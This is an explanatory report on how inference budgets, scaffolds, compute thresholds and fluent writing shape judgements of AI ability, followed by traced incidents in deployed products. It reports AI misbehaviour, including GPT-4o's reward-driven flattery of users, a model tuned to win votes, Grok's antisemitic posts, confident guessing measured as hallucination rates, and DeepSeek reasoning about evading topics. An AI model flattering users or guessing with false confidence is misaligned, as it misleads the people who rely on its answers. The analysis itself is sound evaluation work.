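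A token budget includes the history that the scaffold resends with every call. With a history of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million lasts for only 25 calls, while 50 million lasts for 500. AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers newer models' results more because they could have completed more of those tasks.

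In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used one simple scaffold that summarized long histories and let a model submit another answer. The gains from using more inference compute than evaluators typically allow varied greatly.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
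|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

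Evaluators already allow large token budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't mean that programming needs few tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the largest budget was 625 times the usual one and still made almost no difference, and all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running code. The HealthBench models had no tools and no patient to examine. The FrontierMath result is the least certain in the table because the team used only 12 problems.

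Part of the gain also depends on how the team scored the runs. The team ran each task with and without telling the model whether its answers were right, and counted the best answer in each run either way. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't give this feedback, and may not recognize the best of several answers. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so the feedback is more realistic in the cybersecurity tests.

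*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found clearer limits. In its tests of ten leading models, longer runs stopped helping at some point, and models that produced several answers had trouble picking the right one. The study left out the history-shortening methods that AISI used, so some of the agents it tested might have continued to improve with better memory. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 at different levels of reasoning effort also depended heavily on what the scaffold let the model remember.

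Extra compute may also help attack and defense by different amounts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where agents investigate security incidents. Two benchmarks are too few to show that extra compute generally favors attackers, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that both sides gain equally.

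Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. In a year or two, a small company may be able to afford performance that only a government could pay for today. Scores measured at large budgets are therefore useful for planning ahead, but scores at smaller budgets are more relevant for estimating what most users can do now.

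### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for improvements made after the main training run, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds and methods for choosing among several answers. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

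If a new scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, and training a similar model with ten times the compute would do the same, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Improvements that involved fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

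Compute-equivalent gain makes very different improvements comparable, but the result depends on the task. If extra training barely raises the score on a test, a tool that raises it even slightly will have an enormous compute-equivalent gain. No amount of training can give a model today's news, so the gain from a search engine is infinite for that task. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running new experiments, and the models they reviewed are now old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

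The idea is still useful. Epoch AI made a similar calculation when it estimated that reasoning methods replace about nine-tenths of pretraining. The idea also shows a difficulty for regulators. If the model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations gets a scaffold with a gain of 10, it performs like one trained with 6.3 × 10²⁵, well above the EU threshold, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

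### Legal thresholds for training compute

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". It uses training compute as the first sign of those capabilities. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission and take on the Act's additional duties for the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

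The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists. The company in the example knows it can train its 70 billion weights on about 23.8 trillion tokens before it crosses 10²⁵. A benchmark score is available only after training, varies with the scaffold and budget, and could easily be lowered by a developer who put little effort into the test. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares most small companies and universities. The evidence from Mertens and colleagues supports using a threshold to separate models whose compute differs by factors of a thousand.

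That evidence gives much less support for a sharp compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, while many older and weaker models used more. As training becomes more efficient, the same capability takes fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models. GPT-5 shows that the compute needed for a given capability can fall at the frontier too, although its training compute was probably still far above the European threshold.

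A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers spend more on training. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The technology industry group CCIA called the European threshold "outdated" and complained that the Commission's proposed amendments didn't raise it (Euronews, 2025).

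Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it, but only for a while. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 19 months. A higher threshold would also exempt more of the efficient models that critics already worry about missing.

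Outsiders can't easily check compliance with the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but it inferred this from the model's benchmark scores. An error of less than a factor of two could mean the model is below the threshold. The European Commission can ask the provider for the real figure, but others have to rely on estimates.

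Run-time compute is harder to fit into such a rule. The developer knows the training compute, but the customer often chooses the token budget and may change it for every task. This matters because, in AISI's results, a larger budget raised the time horizon on hacking tasks sevenfold with the same weights. A regulator could use a training-compute threshold only to select models for testing, and then require tests at several run-time budgets. A model below the threshold could still be dangerous.

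## How fluent language affects judgements of ability

Most users don't know how much computation went into an AI or what software surrounds it, so they judge it by what it writes. Judging people this way works fairly well, since someone who explains a tax rule clearly usually knows some tax law. But language models write clearly whether or not their answers are accurate, so this habit can lead people to overrate them. It can also lead people to underrate a model whose answers are terse or awkward.

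### ELIZA

The problem is older than language models. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations mostly by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and applied a template. A template matching "I am" followed by any other words could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

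The templates were in a separate file called a script, and the main script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. Weizenbaum concluded that it was easy to create an "illusion of understanding", and thought this was dangerous because people were starting to base important decisions on computer output. Weizenbaum's paper doesn't give the number of users who made the mistake, but later experiments have used ELIZA as a baseline.

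### Turing tests with and without a persona

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time, then after five minutes picked the one that seemed human. The 284 participants, who were students in San Diego and paid online workers, completed 1,023 of these games. An AI passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person.

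The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| AI | Judged human with the plain prompt | Judged human with the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
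| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA (no prompt) | 23% | |

The weights are the same within each row, so GPT-4.5's 37-point gain comes from the system, not the model. The claim "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" leaves out the instructions the researchers wrote for it and chose as the best of five prompts in an earlier trial.

The model matters too, since GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than Llama with the persona prompt. The two were almost level with the plain prompt, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the difference. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI needs some instructions and a developer could fine-tune the same persona into the weights. Their argument holds for claims about what the models can do, but the plain prompt is a better guide to how they behave when nobody has told them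 how to seem human.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland in which researchers gave a model the same description of the experiment that the human participants got and had it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The model passed, which suggests that guidance on how to appear human needn't come from a person. But the study had only 36 games, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

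Giving interrogators more time didn't help them much. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, interrogators judged GPT-5 human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, both with the persona prompt. They judged ELIZA human 17% of the time.

Interrogators rarely tested ability. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often explained their choices by the style of the writing, and some judged the chatbot ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a model that instantly solved a hard integral would probably have been judged to be an AI.

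This also helps to explain why interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people it competed with. Jones and Bergen argue that it did this by matching what interrogators expected of a person. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and that results may change as people's expectations change.

### AI teammates that nobody announced

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 participants into groups of three that worked by text chat on a reasoning, writing or ethics task. In many groups, one or two of the members were AI agents. Participants weren't told this in advance, unlike interrogators in a Turing test, who know that one of the two witnesses is a machine. After the task, the participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI.

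Participants labeled 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AI. Their sensitivity, a standard measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.12 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.26), where 0 means pure guessing. People who knew more about AI did no better.

A computer program could separate the two groups with high accuracy, so the conversations contained clues. The participants relied on other signs, such as fast replies, smooth writing and a scripted tone, which had little to do with who was human.

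Tone also affected trust. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in AI teammates at 5.22 on average and in human teammates at 5.47. Yan and colleagues had told some of the AI agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian. The supportive agents averaged 5.57 and the contrarian ones 4.87, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between human and AI teammates. Yan and colleagues don't report whether the more trusted teammates gave better advice, so the study is evidence about how people form impressions, not about the agents' ability.

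### Confidence in wrong answers

The best evidence on accuracy comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The team compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, a figure users don't normally see. The comparison used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

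| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no more accurate.

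Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The team deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. This explanation doesn't apply to the AUC figures, which depend only on whether people rated the right answers above the wrong ones.

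A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, of about 9 words, gave only the answer and a confidence level. Longer explanations made people more confident. The evidence was strong, since the data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they affected it equally. But longer explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

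The wording of an explanation also affected people's confidence, which fell when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, people's estimates were more accurate. Their own answers didn't improve, though, because they had no other source of knowledge. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

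These models are old, and the questions had short answers. Newer models may express doubt better. But the effect of length comes from the readers, so there is less reason to expect it to disappear with a new model.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a similar pattern with longer texts. They passed a 195-word news story through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts. Of the 26 facts in the original, about 9 survived. In their experiments, readers found texts from such chains more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. The chain was far longer than usual, and an instruction to share the important parts can be expected to cause some loss, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

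Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may be partly responsible for overconfident explanations. If people who compare answers prefer long, detailed ones, training a model on their preferences will make it write that way. The study doesn't test this, but longer answers do tend to win votes on a public leaderboard.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where a user enters a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how the site calculates ratings from these votes. It assumes that

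chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two models' ratings. If they are equal, each model has a 50% chance. If a is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance. The site finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, and then converts them to a more familiar scale.

A model can get a high rating because its answers are correct, or because they are long and attractively laid out. To separate the two, the site adds a term for style:

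chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × s))

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, and g measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, s is first calculated as the difference in token count divided by the total, which gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The site then rescales s to make the effect of length comparable with those of headings, bold text and lists, and estimates a separate g for each.

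In August 2024, g was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for the others. If two models are equally good, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to about 51%.

Controlling for style changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top-ranked model stayed the same.

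Style control removes the statistical association between length and votes, but not all of that association is bias. Some long answers win because they include useful reasoning, as LMSYS acknowledges, so the correction may take away credit the model deserves. It also can't correct for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a friendly tone. A randomized test that showed voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer would give a better estimate of how length itself affects votes.

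### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on LMArena. The version on the leaderboard, which Meta acknowledged was an "experimental chat version", wasn't the one that people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

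LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers. The experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it also changed its rules.

The persona in the Turing tests was part of the prompt. With Meta's model on LMArena, the difference was probably in the weights, since LMArena describes the model as customized, though Meta didn't publish how it made the changes. In both cases, people applied one system's result to a different system with the same name.

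Style control accounted for only part of the gap, moving the experimental version from 2nd to 5th, still far above 32nd. The rest of the gap could reflect stylistic features that the correction leaves out, or answers that were better in ways voters cared about. Ranks also exaggerate the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The Decoder points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that a low rank was weak evidence of low ability.

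### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence, which people tend to conflate when they hear good English. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", although the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

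In humans, language and reasoning depend on different parts of the brain. The areas that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic, logic puzzles or computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and do sums. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time were close to human level in formal English but patchy in functional competence.

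In The Decoder's report on Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% on a test of understanding long stories with 120,000 tokens of text, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 28.1%. Both models wrote grammatical English, so a reader could not have predicted the gap from their grammar.

Even if language and thought are separate in the brain, it doesn't follow that language models can't think. People who draw that conclusion assume that these models only model language. This is wrong, because training a network to predict text doesn't make it work like the brain's language areas.

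Mahowald and colleagues accept that models learn many non-linguistic abilities from text, and leave open how far this can go. They also note that developers were already turning to other kinds of training and to external tools to improve functional competence. These methods have since worked very well, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show.

If thinking includes finding a proof that no one had found before, the stronger claim is false. Someone could reserve the word "thinking" for conscious thought, but then the claim would no longer be about what these systems can do. The distinction itself still holds, because the proofs show strong formal reasoning, which is only one part of functional competence. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model understands an upset customer.

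Mahowald's later work is more positive about what models show about language. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models learn real grammatical structure and are "hugely informative" about language, though they aren't a complete theory of it. They still accept that a model can master form without mastering function. The journal accepted the article in November 2024, before most of today's reasoning models existed, so it does not assess them.

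### Underrating a model because of its language

Mahowald and colleagues also describe the reverse mistake of concluding that a model is a poor model of language because it reasons poorly. A related mistake is to dismiss good reasoning as "only" fluent text. ELIZA could seem to understand without understanding anything, but that doesn't show that every fluent program is like ELIZA. We know how ELIZA worked, and its rules could not have produced a proof. When people can check the output, for example by running a program the model wrote, they can judge it without considering its fluency.

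Clumsy language can hide ability too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, yet it was very good at competition mathematics. A reader who judged models by the clarity of their answers would have ranked many weaker models above it.

Automatic tests can make the same error. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed its scoring of multiple-choice questions to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". This raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's overall index from 36 to 43. The model had not changed, so the earlier score had partly measured whether it used the expected wording.

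Even a test of grammar needs a fair comparison. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2, an early language model, gave "Snails died the old" a probability about 64 times as high as "The ancient crustaceans expired". The second sentence is improbable mainly because its words are rare, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 was ignorant of grammar. A better test compares sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". On pairs like these, GPT-2 nearly always gave the grammatical version the higher probability.

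### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Fluency is most misleading when a model doesn't know the answer. It can admit this or write a confident guess, and the strongest models differ greatly in which they do. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

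Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first model guesses wrongly 59% of the time and otherwise declines to answer. It gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all the answers it gives. The second guesses wrongly 4% of the time and otherwise declines, so it gives fewer than two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total. Both write equally well, and a user who can't check the answers has little chance of noticing the difference in any one conversation.

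How often a model guesses also has little to do with its overall strength. Carbon ranked first on the company's general index in October and Astra ranked second in November, although Astra guessed about five times as often. The models ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the gap.

Lowering a model's hallucination rate can also mean losing correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its errors from 25% to 5%, because a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly. In earlier studies of factual questions, the AUC was typically between 0.70 and 0.85, which fits the figures from Steyvers and colleagues. The 2026 paper also reports that most frontier models rarely declined to answer. Argon's 4% hallucination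 rate shows that a developer can choose otherwise, but a buyer would also need Argon's accuracy on the whole test to know how many correct answers it withholds.

### What human judges can measure

People's votes are direct evidence of what people like. That may be most of what a company wants to know about the tone of its customer service chatbot. Turing tests directly measure whether an AI can pass for a person in a short chat, which matters for fraud and political manipulation whether or not the AI is intelligent. Neither method needs a correct answer to compare the AI's responses with.

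Judging whether an answer is accurate takes relevant knowledge or a way to check it. A programmer can run code that a model wrote, but a patient usually can't check a diagnosis, so the patient's satisfaction is poor evidence that the diagnosis was right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, feeling knowledgeable wasn't enough to judge accuracy well, but the study didn't recruit proven experts, who might have done much better.

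How people question an AI may also affect how well they judge it. In Jones and Bergen's tests, interrogators who typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions did best. They may have been better interrogators anyway, so these tactics might not help everyone. The students, who could ask about campus life, also did better than the online workers. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 convinced 28% of the students and 42% of the workers that it was human.

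To use human ratings as evidence of ability, a developer could have one group of judges check each answer against a reliable source before rating it, and have a second group rate the answers after only reading them. If a new version of a model improves only in the second group's ratings, it has become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

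## Incidents in deployed products, traced to their cause

Users often notice a change in an AI product before its developer does, but they can rarely tell whether it came from the weights, the instructions or the servers. Since 2025, developers or outside testers have traced the cause in several incidents.

### Training: GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the new version praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI had expected the effect to be subtle, so it had not announced the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

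The fault was in the training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and user feedback for the rest, the honest reply gets a reward of 0.76, against 0.63 for the flattering one. If each counts for half, the flattering reply gets 0.75, against 0.60 for the honest one, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more likely.

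OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. The new version did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. Like the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for votes, the model had learned to please the people who judged it. User approval was part of both the training and the final check, so the check was badly suited to finding this fault.

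OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. A better prompt can therefore reduce the effects of a fault in the weights, so a successful prompt fix is weak evidence that the old prompt caused the problem. Restoring the old weights gives better evidence that the update was at fault, but it undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't measure how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. The old version also showed some flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought a full solution would require larger changes in how developers train models.

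### Instructions: Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. Another possible cause was a line that xAI had added to Grok's public instructions a few days earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that this line was an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

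xAI's investigation blamed an update to the software that feeds Grok on X, made late on 7 July and active for 16 hours. The company called this cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). To find the wording responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts one at a time and observing what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the passages it identified. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. xAI removed the outdated code behind the update and published the new system prompt.

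The ablations are good evidence that these lines triggered the posts, but none of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from what Grok's model had learned or from the posts it was told to imitate. Czopek also thought that training and source material had probably played a role. The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" accurately describes what xAI changed, but it is misleading as an explanation of the posts. xAI could have tested whether its model contributed by giving the same lines to another company's model.

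By xAI's account, Grok's instructions had also been at fault two months earlier, in May, when it engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asks what had happened to that promise and whether tests before the later updates had given any warning. A company can change a few lines of a prompt quickly, which helps it correct mistakes but also lets it release changes without the testing that a new model would get.

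### Routing: the launch of GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. According to VentureBeat, an automatic switch assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions. Many people were disappointed, which Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) attributes partly to how much OpenAI had promised.

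OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the switch had been broken for part of launch day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Suppose the thinking mode answers 80% of hard questions correctly and the fast mode 40%. If the switch sends 90% of hard questions to the thinking mode and the rest to the fast mode, the product answers 76% correctly. If the switch fails and sends them all to the fast mode, the product answers only 40% correctly, even though its weights haven't changed.

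OpenAI repaired the switch, adjusted how it selects a model, and promised to show users which model was answering. The evidence for this cause is weaker than in the other incidents because Altman's short posts don't include the number of prompts that went to the wrong model.

According to Fortune (2025), the outcry was mainly about GPT-5's personality, which users found colder than GPT-4o's and compared to an "overworked secretary". The broken switch also doesn't explain this complaint, because a working one would only have chosen between GPT-5 variants. OpenAI responded by letting paying users go back to GPT-4o.

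### Serving: Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025 some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse, while others noticed no change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the reports to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models. It also said that Anthropic never lowers quality because of high demand.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change made it much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their later messages tended to go there too, so some people were affected far more often than the average suggests.

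Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last bug affected the step where ordinary software picks a token. To save time, this software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a fault sometimes made it leave out the most probable one.

In the earlier example "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software mistakenly drops "all" and divides its probability among the other words in proportion to their own, the probability of "the" rises to 0.59. A reader who saw "So long and thanks for the" would blame the model, although it had given "all" the highest probability.

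Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. Its tests had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

Outsiders could have made one useful comparison, by sending the same prompts to the affected service and to Claude on another company's cloud platform, where the second and third bugs didn't occur. But the third bug was so erratic that a prompt might work once and fail on the next try, so the comparison would have needed many repetitions.

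### Scaffold: Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained about Claude again in March and April 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that several customers canceled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said Anthropic's replies left them feeling "gaslit".

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three changes to the scaffold.

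| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Less thinking per task unless the user changed the setting |
| The scaffold deleted old reasoning after an hour without activity, and a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
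| A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface had no such problems. This supports the conclusion of Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that the models did not cause the problems. The second change also left paying customers with a model that had lost its earlier reasoning, roughly as the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold had made GPT-5.6 Sol play without its own.

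The third change was the hardest to identify because Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same day. A programmer who got worse code on 16 April would naturally have blamed the new model. Anthropic separated the effects of the two changes by removing lines from the system prompt and testing both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models, so the new weights couldn't fully explain the decline.

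Weeks of testing before the release had found no drop. Random variation between reruns can easily hide a 3% difference. It also makes the figure a rough estimate, and Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or reruns it used.

Anthropic raised the default effort again, fixed the deletion bug and withdrew the new instruction. It also promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. An internal experiment and a change in how the program displays reasoning had kept engineers from reproducing the deletion bug. One user quoted by Fortune appreciated the report but didn't trust that every issue had been dealt with.

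### Two causes at once: censorship in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and users quickly found that it wouldn't discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Many assumed that the app was censoring the model and that downloading the weights would avoid the censorship.

The magazine Wired questioned DeepSeek-R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the servers of the American company Together AI, and on one of Wired's own computers. In the app, an answer sometimes began to appear and was then replaced by a refusal, a sign of a filter outside the model. This stopped when Wired ran the model outside the app. But the answers still tended to favor the Chinese government's positions, and in one test the model's chain of thought included a plan to avoid mentioning the Cultural Revolution.

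The app and the weights therefore both contributed. Running R1 on another host removed the filter, but changing the answers themselves took further training, which the search company Perplexity did before releasing the result as R1 1776. The version on Together AI's servers is a better comparison with the app than a copy on an ordinary computer, which is usually a distilled model rather than R1 itself. None of this required DeepSeek's cooperation. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have seen the answers vanish but could not have tested the model without the filter.

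### Model conduct and permissions: Claude on real websites

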